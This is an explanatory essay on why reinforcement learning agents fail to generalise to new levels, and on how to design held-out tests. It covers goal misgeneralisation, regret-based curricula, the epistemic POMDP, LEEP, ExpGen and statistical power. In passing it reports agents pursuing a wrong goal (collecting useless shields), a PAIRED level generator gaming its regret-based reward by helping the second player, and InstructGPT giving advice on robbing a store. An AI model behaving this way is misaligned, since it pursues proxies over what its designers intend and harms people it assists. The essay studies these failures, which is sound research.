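In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, the agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. Shields are worthless once all the monsters are gone. Shah and colleagues trained some agents on 25-step episodes and tested them on 200-step ones. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent that always collects shields does about as well in training as one that collects them only while monsters remain. In the longer test episodes, the trained agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which left less time for apples.

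Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to those trained on 200, because both groups had met situations without monsters. The game's rules were the same in every case. According to a companion post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, the researchers had to adjust the game quite a bit to get such a clean result. At first the agents ran away from the monsters instead of using shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. The experiment shows how the failure can arise but gives little idea of how common it is.

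An agent can also be too unskilled to reach the situations where right and wrong behaviour earn different rewards. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, the agent earns a point for each tree it chops down, and trees grow back more slowly when few remain. A beginner chops so few trees that chopping faster is always better. Once the agent became good at chopping, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent never recovered. The agent kept learning throughout, with no separate test phase, so continual learning doesn't remove the problem.

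A skilled agent has the opposite problem because its experience narrows as it settles into a routine. *Bad Habits* (2023) calls one result *policy confounding*. If an agent always takes the same route, it can work out where it is from a timer or its own previous actions, as it could from the score and timer display in *Sonic*. These cues work only because of the agent's habits, and they fail once something such as a patch of ice forces it off the route. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes this from the usual tests, which change the rewards, images or rules, because here the environment stays the same and only the route changes.

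One remedy, used in *Explore-Go* (2024), is to begin every training episode with random actions, so the agent has to solve the level from many different positions. On four simple training tasks, ordinary PPO played almost perfectly but did not play reliably when the background colour changed. The paper suggests that the agent had trained almost entirely on its own best route and had probably overfitted to the colours along it. With the random start, the agent learned more slowly, ended with a similar training score and did much better on the new background.

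A later version, *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024), used 200 training layouts of a four-room maze and 200 test layouts that the agent could not have reached by exploring the training ones. Exploration still improved the test results, although PPO's training performance got worse. Exploration seems to work like data augmentation, by showing the agent more situations in which the irrelevant features vary, since the benefit can't come from having visited the test situations.

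### Choosing levels by regret

If distinguishing levels exist but are rare, the training procedure can look for them and use them more often. The difficulty is to find them without knowing what the rival behaviour is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use *regret*, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the policy's own:

G(π, ℓ) = max R(π′, ℓ) − R(π, ℓ)

with the maximum over all policies π′. A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when the cheese is somewhere else. The levels with the highest regret are therefore the distinguishing ones, at least once the mouse has learned to get around. A low score alone would be a worse guide. If a wall seals off the cheese, the mouse scores zero, but so would any other policy, so its regret is zero and there is nothing to learn from the level.

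*Minimax regret* means choosing the policy whose highest regret on any level is as low as possible. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy plays every level optimally, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on every level, and hence on any mixture of levels. This bound is Abdel Sadek and colleagues' second theorem, and unlike their first, it doesn't depend on how rare the distinguishing levels are. When the agent can't see what kind of level it is facing, even the best policy may have some regret, and the guarantee weakens accordingly.

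Practical methods only approximate this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one that generates levels, estimates the policy's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest estimates in a store for training. A second method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels and keeps an edited version if its estimated regret is high. Suppose 10 of 1,000 generated levels have the cheese away from the corner. Ordinary training would use those levels 1% of the time. If the regret estimates were accurate, a store of the 20 levels with the highest regret would contain all 10. Training on that store would use them at least half the time.

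In the experiments, this usually worked. When 1% of generated levels had the cheese away from the corner, every regret-based method learned to find it, while ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be like this. Some methods still worked with much smaller shares. When given the exact maximum return for each level, ACCEL did well in all three games at every share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000.

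Calculating the exact maximum return required a solver written for each game, which most games don't have. The alternative was to use the highest return the agent had achieved on a level. In Keys and Chests, this failed badly enough that ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Suppose a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one. If it now opens one every time, its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is two chests. The estimate is too low on levels the agent has never played well, so the method passes over the levels the agent most needs to train on.

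Methods that select levels by regret also can't select levels that never appear. When the generator produced no levels where right and wrong behaviour differ, the methods failed unless ACCEL's edits could create some, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner. Someone still has to provide a set of possible levels that includes such levels.

Work in 2026 has focused on how regret is estimated. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) that current approximations fail to identify challenging levels. Their new measure did better, and combining it with more frequent feedback to the level generator consistently beat existing methods, especially in larger environments. They were looking for hard levels in general, so it remains open whether the measure would fix the failure in Keys and Chests. *Scaling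 Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an argument that regret estimates become noisy when rewards are sparse, as they are in many games with a single goal.

Optimising an estimate of regret can also go wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this in PAIRED, an earlier method that trains a second player and estimates regret as that player's return minus the learner's. A level generator earns reward for making this difference large. It is meant to do this by finding levels that the learner should be able to play, but it can also earn reward simply by helping the second player.

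### Is the designer at fault?

One could object that none of this is a failure of learning. The designer wanted the agent to seek the coin but supplied only levels where running to the right earned the same reward, so the agent learned to run to the right.

This seems largely correct for the original moved-coin experiment. Nothing in the training levels favours the coin over the right-hand end, and only the designer's intention makes one of them the wrong goal. Failing the moved-coin test is therefore weak evidence of a defect in the learning algorithm, but strong evidence that the agent will not do what the designer wants when the coin moves.

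The objection is less useful for deciding what to repair. CoinRun's reward function is correct, since it gives nothing to an agent that runs past the coin. Shah and colleagues describe the feedback in such cases as underspecified rather than incorrect. *Outer vs inner misalignment* similarly separates failures caused mainly by wrong training rewards from those caused mainly by the learner's inductive biases. Rewriting the reward for moved-coin levels would not affect the policy, because those levels never occur in training. The designer has to change the training levels or the learner, or supply the missing information in another way.

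An agent may need very little extra information to learn the right goal. Armstrong and colleagues' company has a proprietary method that uses images from levels where the coin has been moved, without any rewards, to generate two possible goals. A person then picks one. After further training on its own estimate of the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

A wrong reward is harder to tell from a wrong generalisation when people provide the rewards. The companion post by Shah and colleagues discusses InstructGPT, a language model trained on human ratings, which gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. This would be goal misgeneralisation if the raters would have preferred a refusal. But the developers had told raters to put helpfulness first, and guessed that ratings of such answers would have varied.

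The objection is weakest when the training rewards separate the behaviours. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' corner maze, 1% of levels throughout training distinguished the two behaviours and had correct rewards, but ordinary training still produced mice that went to the corner. The designer could be blamed only for including too few of these levels. Selecting levels by regret can increase their share, but it relies on the reward being right on rare levels, which a designer is least likely to have checked. If the reward is wrong on those levels, the method will reinforce the wrong behaviour more strongly.

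## Why the best policy for the training levels can be wrong for new ones

The *sample-optimal policy*, the one with the highest possible score on the training levels, can be a poor choice for new levels even when both sets of levels come from the same source and every reward is correct. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that this is because an agent can be certain what to do on a level it has trained on, but has to act while unsure on a new one, where the policy that was best under certainty may do badly.

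### The zookeeper

In Ghosh and colleagues' example, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of all the habitats, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. Or it can follow a hand-drawn map that clearly marks the otter enclosure, which works whenever the robot reads the map correctly.

With a limited number of training zoos, the robot can learn to read every training map perfectly. Following the map then scores 100% in training and looking through windows scores 95%, so any method that selects policies by training score will choose the map. But the robot will misread some new maps. If it reads 90% of them correctly, the sample-optimal policy of following the map will find the otters in 90% of new zoos, while looking through windows would have found them in 95%.

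The scores don't depend on luck, and the robot has the right goal, unlike the agents that ran past the moved coin. Training in more zoos would help the robot learn to read new maps, and using the map becomes the better choice once it can read more than 95% of them. Until then, a better optimiser only makes the robot rely more on the map.

### Worlds that fit the evidence

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model of a game in which the agent can see everything relevant. If something relevant is hidden, like the other players' cards in poker, the model is a partially observed MDP, or POMDP. The zookeeper's task is an MDP, because the map shows where the otters are. But a robot that can't reliably read the map is in much the same position as one that can't see it. Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem the *epistemic POMDP*, where "epistemic" means the uncertainty comes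 from the agent's lack of knowledge.

The epistemic POMDP includes every world that fits what the agent saw in training, where a world is a whole game, including the levels the agent has never played. These worlds have the same training levels but differ in some of the others. At the start of each episode, one world is drawn at random, with higher probability for worlds that the evidence makes more plausible. The agent has to play in that world without knowing which one it is.

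Formally, let P(M) be a prior, a probability for each world M before training, and let D be the evidence from the training levels. Together they give a posterior, P(M | D). An episode starts by drawing M from the posterior, and M then stays fixed until the episode ends. The full state is the pair (M, s), where s is the situation in the game, but the agent observes only s. If J_M(π) is the expected return of policy π in world M, the policy's value in the epistemic POMDP is

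J_po(π) = E[J_M(π)], with M drawn from P(M | D)

Ghosh and colleagues prove that this value equals the policy's expected test return. If the true world was drawn from the prior, the posterior gives the correct probability of each possible world given the evidence, so both quantities are the same average. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP is therefore also the best one for new levels, on average over the worlds that could be true.

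The result depends on having the right prior, which nobody knows for a real video game. A prior that favours the wrong worlds leads to a policy suited to those worlds. Even with a good prior, calculating the posterior is infeasible for most games. The result therefore describes what an agent should aim for, but not a practical way to achieve it.

This explains why standard algorithms look for the wrong kind of policy. Every MDP has an optimal policy that ignores the past and never acts at random, and that is the kind they look for. In a POMDP, the best policy usually needs memory, because earlier events in the episode are clues to the hidden world. Without memory, the best policy may have to act at random.

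### Guessing the label of an image

Ghosh and colleagues tested this with FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures with ten possible labels. In each episode, the agent sees one image and guesses its label. It loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is correct, which ends the episode. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the agent can see the whole image, so only the correspondence between images and labels is hidden from it.

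A DQN agent was trained on 10,000 images with a limit of 20 guesses per episode. On new images, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess until the episode ended. Two other agents did as well as DQN on the training images and better on new ones. One guessed at random after a wrong first guess, and the other worked through the labels from most to least likely.

To calculate the size of the difference in a similar game, suppose the limit is 100 guesses and the agent's first guess is right for every training image and for 80% of new images. When it is wrong, the true label is equally likely to be any of the other nine.

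| Policy | Points lost per training image | Points lost per new image |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the first guess | 0 | 20 |
| Guess at random every time | 9 | 9 |
| Guess at random after a wrong first guess | 0 | 2 |
| Try the labels by elimination | 0 | 1 |

Repeating the first guess loses 100 points on one new image in five, an average of 20 per image. Random guessing is right one time in ten, so it makes nine wrong guesses on average before the right one. Elimination makes five wrong guesses on average when the first is wrong, which happens on one image in five, so it averages one wrong guess per image. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (Rahme, 2022), a doctoral thesis by one of the paper's authors, makes the same point: a completely random policy will eventually find the right label, while a deterministic one may never do so.

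Whether random guessing is better than repeating the first guess depends on the guess limit and how often the first guess is wrong, though. With the experiment's limit of 20 guesses, repeating would lose 4 points on average and random guessing about 8. Random guessing becomes better when the limit is 45 or more. With a limit of 100, it is better only if the agent's first guess is wrong for more than 9% of new images.

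In the zookeeper's problem, looking through the windows scores worse in training than following the map, whereas elimination in the image game ties with repeating the first guess and so is just as sample-optimal. But training gives no extra reward for learning elimination, because an agent whose first guess is always right never needs a second one.

An agent without memory can't eliminate labels, but it can vary its guesses. If label y is correct with probability p_y, and the agent chooses it with probability π_y every time, the expected number of wrong guesses with no time limit is

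Σ p_y / π_y − 1

This is smallest when π_y is proportional to the square root of p_y. In the example, the agent should choose its favourite label 40% of the time and each of the others about 6.7% of the time. It would then lose 4 points on average, compared with 20 if it always chose its favourite. This problem doesn't arise in ordinary image classification, where the agent has only one guess and should always choose its favourite.

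The blog post *Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021) describes a similar problem in mazes. An agent sees the whole maze from above and always takes the step it considers most likely to be on the shortest path. If a wall blocks that step, the picture doesn't change, so the agent keeps making the same choice and never gets out.

### Losing to random play

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a policy can be optimal in almost every world that fits the evidence and still do worse than uniformly random play. In their example, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, "stay" and "switch". Staying always earns 0. Switching earns 1 in world A but costs c in world B, and the evidence gives B a probability of only ε. Always switching is optimal in A, so it is optimal with probability 1 − ε. Its average reward per step is

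(1 − ε) · 1 − ε · c = 1 − (c + 1)ε

Random play switches half the time, so on average it earns half as much as always switching. When c is greater than 1/ε − 1, both averages are negative, and random play loses half as much. For example, if ε is 1% and c is 199, always switching loses 1 point per step and random play loses half a point.

The proof shows that this is possible, not that it is common. Random play scores higher here only because it takes the dangerous action less often, and always staying would score higher still. The example also depends on a very large loss. If a game's returns all lie within a range of R points, a policy that is optimal with probability 1 − ε can average at most εR points less than any other policy, because it can do worse only in the remaining worlds. When ε is 1% and returns run from 0 to 10, that limit is 0.1 points. In the image game, the first guess is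 wrong 20% of the time and an episode can lose 100 points, so the limit is 20 points, and repeating the first guess averages 19 points less than elimination.

The best action under uncertainty can even be one that isn't best in any world. In another of Ghosh and colleagues' examples, worlds A and B are equally likely, and there are two ways to switch. One gains 1 point in A and loses 2 in B, and the other loses 2 in A and gains 1 in B. Either way of switching loses half a point per step on average, so an agent without memory should always stay, although staying is never the best action in A or in B. Combining the optimal policies for the two worlds would never produce this behaviour.

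An agent with memory can do better by experimenting. It tries one of the switches, and the reward shows which world it is in. The first step loses half a point on average, but every later step earns a full point, so experimenting increases the expected total reward in any episode of two steps or more.

### Randomness in the right places

Making the policy more random everywhere, for instance with the bonus for varied actions that PPO often includes, can fail badly on new levels. Ghosh and colleagues show this with the example of a branching path.

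Suppose the agent makes 20 left-or-right choices in a row. The goal is either at the far left or at the far right, with equal probability, and any other endpoint sends the agent back to the start. A policy that always goes left never succeeds if the goal is on the right. A policy that chooses at random at every fork has a chance of less than one in a million per attempt. The best policy without memory chooses at random at the first fork and then keeps going the same way, which succeeds half the time. If it also takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each of the other 19 forks, its chance per attempt drops to

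½ · 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 6.8%

Randomness helps at the first fork, where the correct direction is uncertain, and hurts at all the others. Rahme concludes that a policy's randomness should reflect the agent's uncertainty. In practice, this requires some way to measure that uncertainty.

### LEEP

Ghosh and colleagues propose LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP) as a practical method, which uses disagreement between several policies as a sign of uncertainty.

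1. Draw levels at random from the training set, allowing repeats, to make several overlapping sets. Each set stands for one world that fits the evidence. If there are 200 training levels and each set consists of 200 draws, it contains about 127 different levels.
2. Train a separate policy on each set with PPO. Ghosh and colleagues used four policies.
3. Combine the policies by taking, for each action, the highest probability that any of them gives it, and then rescaling these numbers to add up to 1.
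4. During training, penalise each policy for differing from the combined one. At test time, play the combined policy.

Suppose there are two actions, left and right. If all four policies go left with probability 0.9, so does LEEP's combined policy. If three go left with probability 0.9 and the fourth goes right with probability 0.9, the combined policy goes each way half the time, while a simple average of the four would still go left 70% of the time.

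A theorem motivates the penalty by showing that the combined policy's value in the approximate problem is at least the policies' average return on their own sets, minus a constant times their average disagreement. The constant is √2 · r_max / (1 − γ)², where r_max is the largest possible reward in one step. With γ = 0.999, a usual value for Procgen, the constant is about 1.4 million times r_max. LEEP gives its penalty a weight of 1, so the theorem is a reason for the design but doesn't usefully guarantee the combined policy's value.

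Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games that had shown large generalisation gaps, with 200 training levels. After 25 million steps, LEEP averaged 6.53 on new Maze levels and 3.73 on new Heist levels, compared with 5.11 and 2.84 for PPO. The Heist result is modest, since an agent trained with the screen hidden scores about 3.5. The difference was small in BigFish and almost zero in Dodgeball, though LEEP outscored PPO in Dodgeball with longer training. In Maze, an ensemble without the penalty and a version that averaged the four policies both scored higher than PPO but lower than LEEP.

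The result with only 50 training mazes supports the theory more directly. As PPO trained, its score on new mazes fell below that of the random policy it started from. LEEP did not show this decline.

### Exploring during the test

When LEEP's policies disagree, the agent acts more randomly, which is an inefficient way to gather information. ExpGen, the method in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023), trains a separate policy to explore. ExpGen also explores during the test, whereas EDE, the method of Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, explores during training to gain experience.

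The explorer gets no reward from the game. At each step it earns

log ‖sₜ − s′‖

where sₜ is a shrunken version of the current screen and s′ is the second most similar screen from earlier in the episode. It therefore earns more for reaching places unlike those it has already visited. It also has a memory, so it can keep track of where it has been.

Exploration carried over to new levels surprisingly well. With 200 training levels, the explorer's score fell by 1.7% on new levels in Maze, 8.5% in Jumper and 4.3% in Miner. The scores of policies trained on the game's reward fell by 38.8%, 27.5% and 13.1%. In a separate set of Maze runs, the explorer's score fell by 7.7%, still a small drop by comparison. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that a policy trained without rewards can't memorise where the rewards are, but they don't explain why it also copes so well with new layouts.

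The explorer can't solve a maze by itself. It learns to avoid the goal, because reaching it ends the episode and stops its reward. ExpGen therefore also trains ten policies on the game's reward. If enough of them agree on an action (six in Maze and eight in Heist), the agent takes it. Otherwise the explorer takes over for a small, random number of steps, which keeps the agent from going back and forth between the same two places. These steps are meant to bring the agent to a place where the policies agree again.

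The table shows scores in Maze, where solving a level earns 10 points. All the methods trained on 200 levels.

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.1 | 5.6 |
| PPO with memory | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| Ensemble, random action when it disagrees | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| LEEP | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| ExpGen | 9.6 | 8.2 |

The training scores are all within half a point of each other, while the scores on new levels range from 5.4 to 8.2. Most of ExpGen's gain comes from the trained explorer, because the score reaches only 6.2 when random actions replace the explorer. Zisselman and colleagues seem to have chosen some settings using test scores, but the scores for the settings they compared differed by about half a point at most, far less than ExpGen's lead over PPO.

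In Heist, ExpGen scored 7.4 on new levels, against 2.4 for PPO and 4.5 for LEEP. This comparison is harder to interpret because ExpGen also scored much higher than PPO on the training levels, 9.4 against 6.1.

### Why memory alone doesn't help

The best policy under uncertainty usually needs memory, but the Maze results suggest that an agent with memory may not learn it. Adding memory to PPO slightly lowered its score on new levels. Ghosh and colleagues found much the same when they added a network that used the episode so far to identify the training level. The network was right more than 99% of the time, but the agent scored about the same as ordinary PPO on new mazes and worse in BigFish.

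Memory can even help an agent memorise levels. Zisselman and colleagues hid the walls and the goal of each maze, so the agent could see only its own position. After training on 128 mazes, an agent with memory still solved 85% of them, apparently by working out from its own movements which maze it was in, but it did no better than a random policy on new mazes.

The image game helps explain this. An agent that knows its training levels only has to find out which level it is on during an episode, so training rewards it for using its memory to recognise levels. To learn to recover from mistakes, it needs practice in situations where it is really unsure. LEEP and ExpGen avoid the need for this practice by building the response to uncertainty into the way they combine their policies.

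### How much of the gap this explains

The average loss on new levels depends on how often the agent is wrong and how many points it loses per error. In the image game, where the agent is wrong on 20% of new images, repeating the first guess loses 0.2 × 100 = 20 points on average and elimination loses 0.2 × 5 = 1. More training levels or a better network reduce the error rate, and a better response to uncertainty reduces the points lost per error. If the agent is wrong on only 1% of new images, repeating loses 1 point on average and elimination loses 0.05, so the choice between them matters much less.

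The argument is also weaker when a wrong step kills the agent, as touching an obstacle does in CoinRun. The agent then can't learn from the mistake, and exploring could be worse than following its best guess. Zisselman and colleagues warn that exploration should be limited where a wrong action could be disastrous. They suggest having the agent also estimate the value of each action so it can avoid the dangerous ones, but they haven't tested this.

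Results vary considerably across the sixteen Procgen games. In Maze, PPO scored 3.5 points lower on new levels than on training levels. ExpGen scored 2.6 points higher than PPO on new levels, which is about three-quarters of that drop. Most of the drop in Maze therefore seems to come from how the agent behaves when it is unsure.

In BigFish, by contrast, ExpGen did much worse than IDAAC, a method by Raileanu and Fergus that discourages reliance on irrelevant features. ExpGen raised PPO's score from 2.9 to 6.0, while IDAAC scored 18.5, and adding ExpGen to IDAAC did not change its score. In Maze, the same addition raised IDAAC's score from 5.6 to 7.8. In five games, including CoinRun and StarPilot, the best setting required only one of ExpGen's ten policies to support an action, which in effect switches off the explorer.

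LEEP's results are more mixed. When Zisselman and colleagues ran it on all sixteen games, it beat PPO on new levels in only three: Maze, Heist and BigFish. On new levels of Miner, it scored 1.1 and PPO scored 7.8. But LEEP scored only 1.9 on Miner's training levels, where PPO scored 11.3, and doubling the training time didn't help. LEEP had failed to learn the game, so this result is evidence against the method but only weak evidence about the theory behind it.

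## How to set up a held-out test

Researchers sometimes choose a method's settings using the same levels they later test it on, as Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu did with their 5×5 grid. A held-out test is mainly meant to prevent this. Before an agent plays its first test level, the tester should decide what is new about the test levels, which policy will play them and how many it will play.

### Decide what should be new

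The right test levels depend on the claim. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a simulated task in which a tester can set friction and gravity. During training, either one varies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. The table builds on this example.

| Kind of test | Friction and gravity | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh levels from the same source | New draws from the training values | Dependence on the particular training levels |
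| Interpolation | 0.75 and 1, if training skipped friction from 0.7 to 0.8 | Skill at values between familiar ones |
| New combination | 0.5 and 0.5 | Skill when familiar variations occur together |
| Extrapolation | 0.2 and 0.5 | Skill outside the training range |
| One changed factor | 0.2 and 1 | The effect of low friction alone |

The same-source test is worth running alongside any of the others, to separate the effect of the change from the effect of having a finite training set.

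*Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory* (2019) tests both interpolation and extrapolation. Agents train on small and large versions of each memory task, where size may be the number of trials or the length of a delay. Medium versions then test interpolation, and extra-large ones test extrapolation. An agent that handles medium delays but not extra-large ones has learned more than how to handle two fixed delays, though it may still depend on the range it trained on.

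A generator controlled only by a seed is suitable for little beyond same-source tests. A new seed changes the layout, objects and colours at once, so a tester can't isolate one factor without labelling the levels or taking the generator apart. Kirk and colleagues therefore prefer generators that let the tester control some factors. They also see no reason to expect standard algorithms to extrapolate to factor values absent from training.

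### Divide levels, not episodes

Suppose an agent trains on 10 mazes and plays each one 1,000 times. If someone sets aside a random tenth of those 10,000 episodes for testing, the test episodes will take place in the same 10 mazes, and an agent that has memorised the mazes will pass. Splitting individual frames is worse, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The tester has to split the levels, or the seeds that generate them.

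Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the random seed is the only source of noise in most simulators, so separate training and test data require separate seeds. In one of their tasks, an agent uncovers a hidden picture piece by piece and guesses what it shows. Because a single picture produces many partly uncovered views, they count pictures rather than views as training examples. Even with 10,000 training pictures, their agents did worse on new pictures than on the ones they had trained on.

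Different seeds can produce the same level if the generator has few possible layouts. A game with only 50 will soon repeat one, so it's worth checking for duplicates before training.

The developer then splits the seeds into three sets. The agent learns from the *training set*. The developer uses the *validation set* to choose between checkpoints, settings and versions of the method, and doesn't use the *test set* until those choices are final. With a generator like CoinRun's, a developer could train on seeds 0 to 499, validate on seeds 10,000 to 10,999 and test on seeds 20,000 to 21,999.

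The validation set is needed because the training score can keep rising after performance on new levels has started to fall. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau saw this in a task where an agent throws a ball into one of five boxes. With a single training seed, the policy at first improved slightly on the test seeds, then got worse as it overfitted. A validation set would show roughly when to stop training. But picking the checkpoint with the best validation score inflates that score, so the reported score has to come from levels not used for training or validation.

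The training set can be small, like the 500 levels that Cobbe and colleagues recommend for Procgen's hard setting, or it can include everything except the seeds reserved for testing. Kirk and colleagues say the second approach checks for little beyond memorisation, but they still think it should replace testing on the training environment as the default throughout reinforcement learning.

### How a test set wears out

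A test set gives an unbiased result the first time it is used. If a developer then changes the agent and keeps the change only because the test score went up, the test levels are no longer held out.

In a game that pays 10 points for a win and nothing for a loss, 20 versions of an agent that each truly win 30% of levels have a true average score of 3. On 500 test levels, each version's measured average has a standard error of about 0.2 points. If the versions win on unrelated levels, the best of the 20 will score about 3.4 on average. With 5,000 test levels, it would score about 3.1. A larger test set therefore reduces the inflation caused by using test scores to pick the best version, but doesn't eliminate it.

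When a generator produces the levels, researchers can easily draw new test seeds for each final comparison. With hand-made levels, they have to either limit access to the test set or rely on users to share how they got their results. *OpenAI Gym* (2016) describes a widely used collection of reinforcement learning environments that took the second approach. The collection had no hidden test set, so the paper asked users to publish their code and settings to let others judge whether they had overfitted.

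ALFRED, a benchmark in which agents follow written instructions to do household tasks in simulated rooms, has separate rooms for training, validation and testing. Its server accepts one test submission per account each week. Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) used these separate rooms to choose and test a model in *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets*. Their model learned from recorded demonstrations rather than by trial and error, but the problem of choosing a version is the same. They picked the version that did best in the unseen validation rooms, where it completed 13.8% of tasks and a competing model, ABP, completed 12.55%. In the unseen test rooms, their model completed 8.57% and ABP completed 15.43%.

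The lead in the validation rooms was only 1.25 points and may have been luck, since runs of the same model with different training seeds varied by about 3 points. Luck is a less likely explanation for the deficit of almost 7 points in the test rooms. Kim and colleagues suspect that their design choices had come to suit how the validation rooms looked. This seems plausible, because the simulator has only 120 rooms and the validation set can contain only some of them, however many instructions it has for each.

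They also suspect that such reversals are common but rarely published. A researcher who gets a bad test score usually keeps changing the model until the score improves, which turns the test set into another validation set.

### Freeze the policy and fix the test seeds

The test should measure one policy. Many programs instead log a running average of recent episodes while training continues, and Keshari found that six of eleven Procgen codebases report test scores this way. If a policy improves from 2 points to 8 over those episodes, the program may report 5, which doesn't describe the policy at the start or the end. The tester should save a checkpoint, stop all learning, and state the rule for choosing actions.

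The rule for choosing the checkpoint also needs to be fixed in advance, because scores can vary a lot even late in training. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), the typical standard deviation of the return over a run's last 20 checkpoints was between 5 and 21 points for agents based on DQN, and at most 0.6 for the paper's own method. The paper averages each run's returns over its last checkpoints to smooth out this variation. That is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but someone who wants to use one of the policies needs that policy's own score.

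Using different checkpoint rules for different algorithms can reverse their ranking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examines a benchmark in which agents get only two to three hours of play in each of 26 Atari games. In the published results, an algorithm called CURL beat an older one called DER. But CURL's score came from a procedure that involved taking a maximum, while DER's came from the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's procedure, DER did far better than CURL's published result, and their own runs strongly suggested that DER was the better algorithm.

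Fixing the seeds that draw the test levels lets others repeat the test and lets every policy play the same levels. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), for example, tests every policy on 100 episodes with seeds 20,000,000 to 20,000,099. Keshari reports that two choices in his own test code changed a conclusion, the seed for drawing levels and the statistical test. This is a good reason to write down both the seeds and the analysis beforehand.

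Fixing the seeds of the *training* runs doesn't make a result more reliable. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the algorithm might not do well with other seeds, and that a particular set of seeds may favour one algorithm over another.

### How many test levels

Suppose a tester wants to compare two policies in the game that pays 10 or 0, where both win about 30% of the time, and wants to be able to detect a difference of 0.5 points. The variance of one episode's return is

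σ² = 10² · 0.3 · 0.7 = 21

The number of independent episodes needed for each policy is approximately

n = 2σ² (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

where δ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. With δ = 0.5,

n = 2 · 21 · 7.84 / 0.25 ≈ 1,300

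This is far more than most tests use. Keshari's test is fairly careful, with 384 episodes per trained policy on each set of levels. In this game, that would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.9 points between two policies, if the episodes were independent.

Test episodes are independent only if each one takes place on its own randomly drawn level. If each policy instead plays a separate set of 100 levels, 13 times each, and the outcome depends only on the level, the smallest difference the tester could reliably detect is about 1.8 points.

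The number falls considerably if both policies play the *same* levels. Suppose policy A wins 35% of levels and policy B wins 30%, and they mostly win on the same ones. Both win on 27% of levels, only A wins on 8%, and only B wins on 3%. On each level, the difference between their returns is 10, 0 or −10, and its variance is

10² · (0.08 + 0.03) − 0.5² = 10.75

The number of levels needed is 10.75 · 7.84 / 0.25, or about 340. Testing each policy on a separate set of levels would require about 1,370 levels per policy. Pairing helps here because it cancels the luck of drawing easy or hard levels. If the two policies' results on each level were unrelated, pairing would not reduce the number of levels needed per policy.

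To benefit from this, the tester has to analyse the differences. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends reporting a confidence interval for the difference between the two policies, which also shows how large the difference is. It warns that the common shortcut of checking whether the policies' separate confidence intervals overlap can miss a difference that the paired analysis would detect.

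Pairing can also fail if the agent and the game take their random numbers from one shared generator. Setting a larger network's starting weights uses more of these numbers, so the game then gets different ones and starts in a different position, even though both experiments have the same seed. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* suggests giving the agent and the game separate generators.

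### Variation over levels and over training runs

A test on 1,300 levels can measure one policy well but provide little information about the algorithm that produced it, because another training run with a different seed may produce a much better or worse policy. Variation over levels matters to someone who will use this policy, but someone who will train a new one needs to know how much results vary between training runs.

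Suppose an algorithm produces policies whose true values have a standard deviation of 1 point. A researcher trains five of them and tests each on 1,300 levels of the game above. Each policy's score has a standard error of only 0.13 points, but the average over the five runs has a standard error of at least 1/√5, or about 0.45 points, however many levels are tested. Variation between levels and variation between training runs therefore need separate error bars. Pooling all 6,500 episodes into one interval would greatly understate the uncertainty in the algorithm's average.

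The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls reporting a single seed "an anecdote" rather than evaluation. This is right for claims about an algorithm, but one training run is enough for a claim about a single finished policy if there are many test levels and none were used to choose the policy.

The number of runs needed depends on how often training goes badly wrong. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* reports that about 5% of DQN runs on a task called PuddleWorld end with very low returns. A sample of ten runs has a 60% chance of including none of these failures. In one such sample, several standard methods produced confidence intervals that missed the true average. About 20 runs were enough for accurate intervals and 30 for an accurate average. The paper concludes that five runs are almost never enough for strong claims.

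*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, gives more recent figures from eight tasks with 20 runs per method. The 95% interval extended about 90% of the average score to either side with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. Further runs generally narrowed it little, but the hardest tasks still had intervals of about 30% with 20 runs because agents occasionally failed to learn. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first few runs happened to score similarly. A narrow interval from three runs is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm is reliable.

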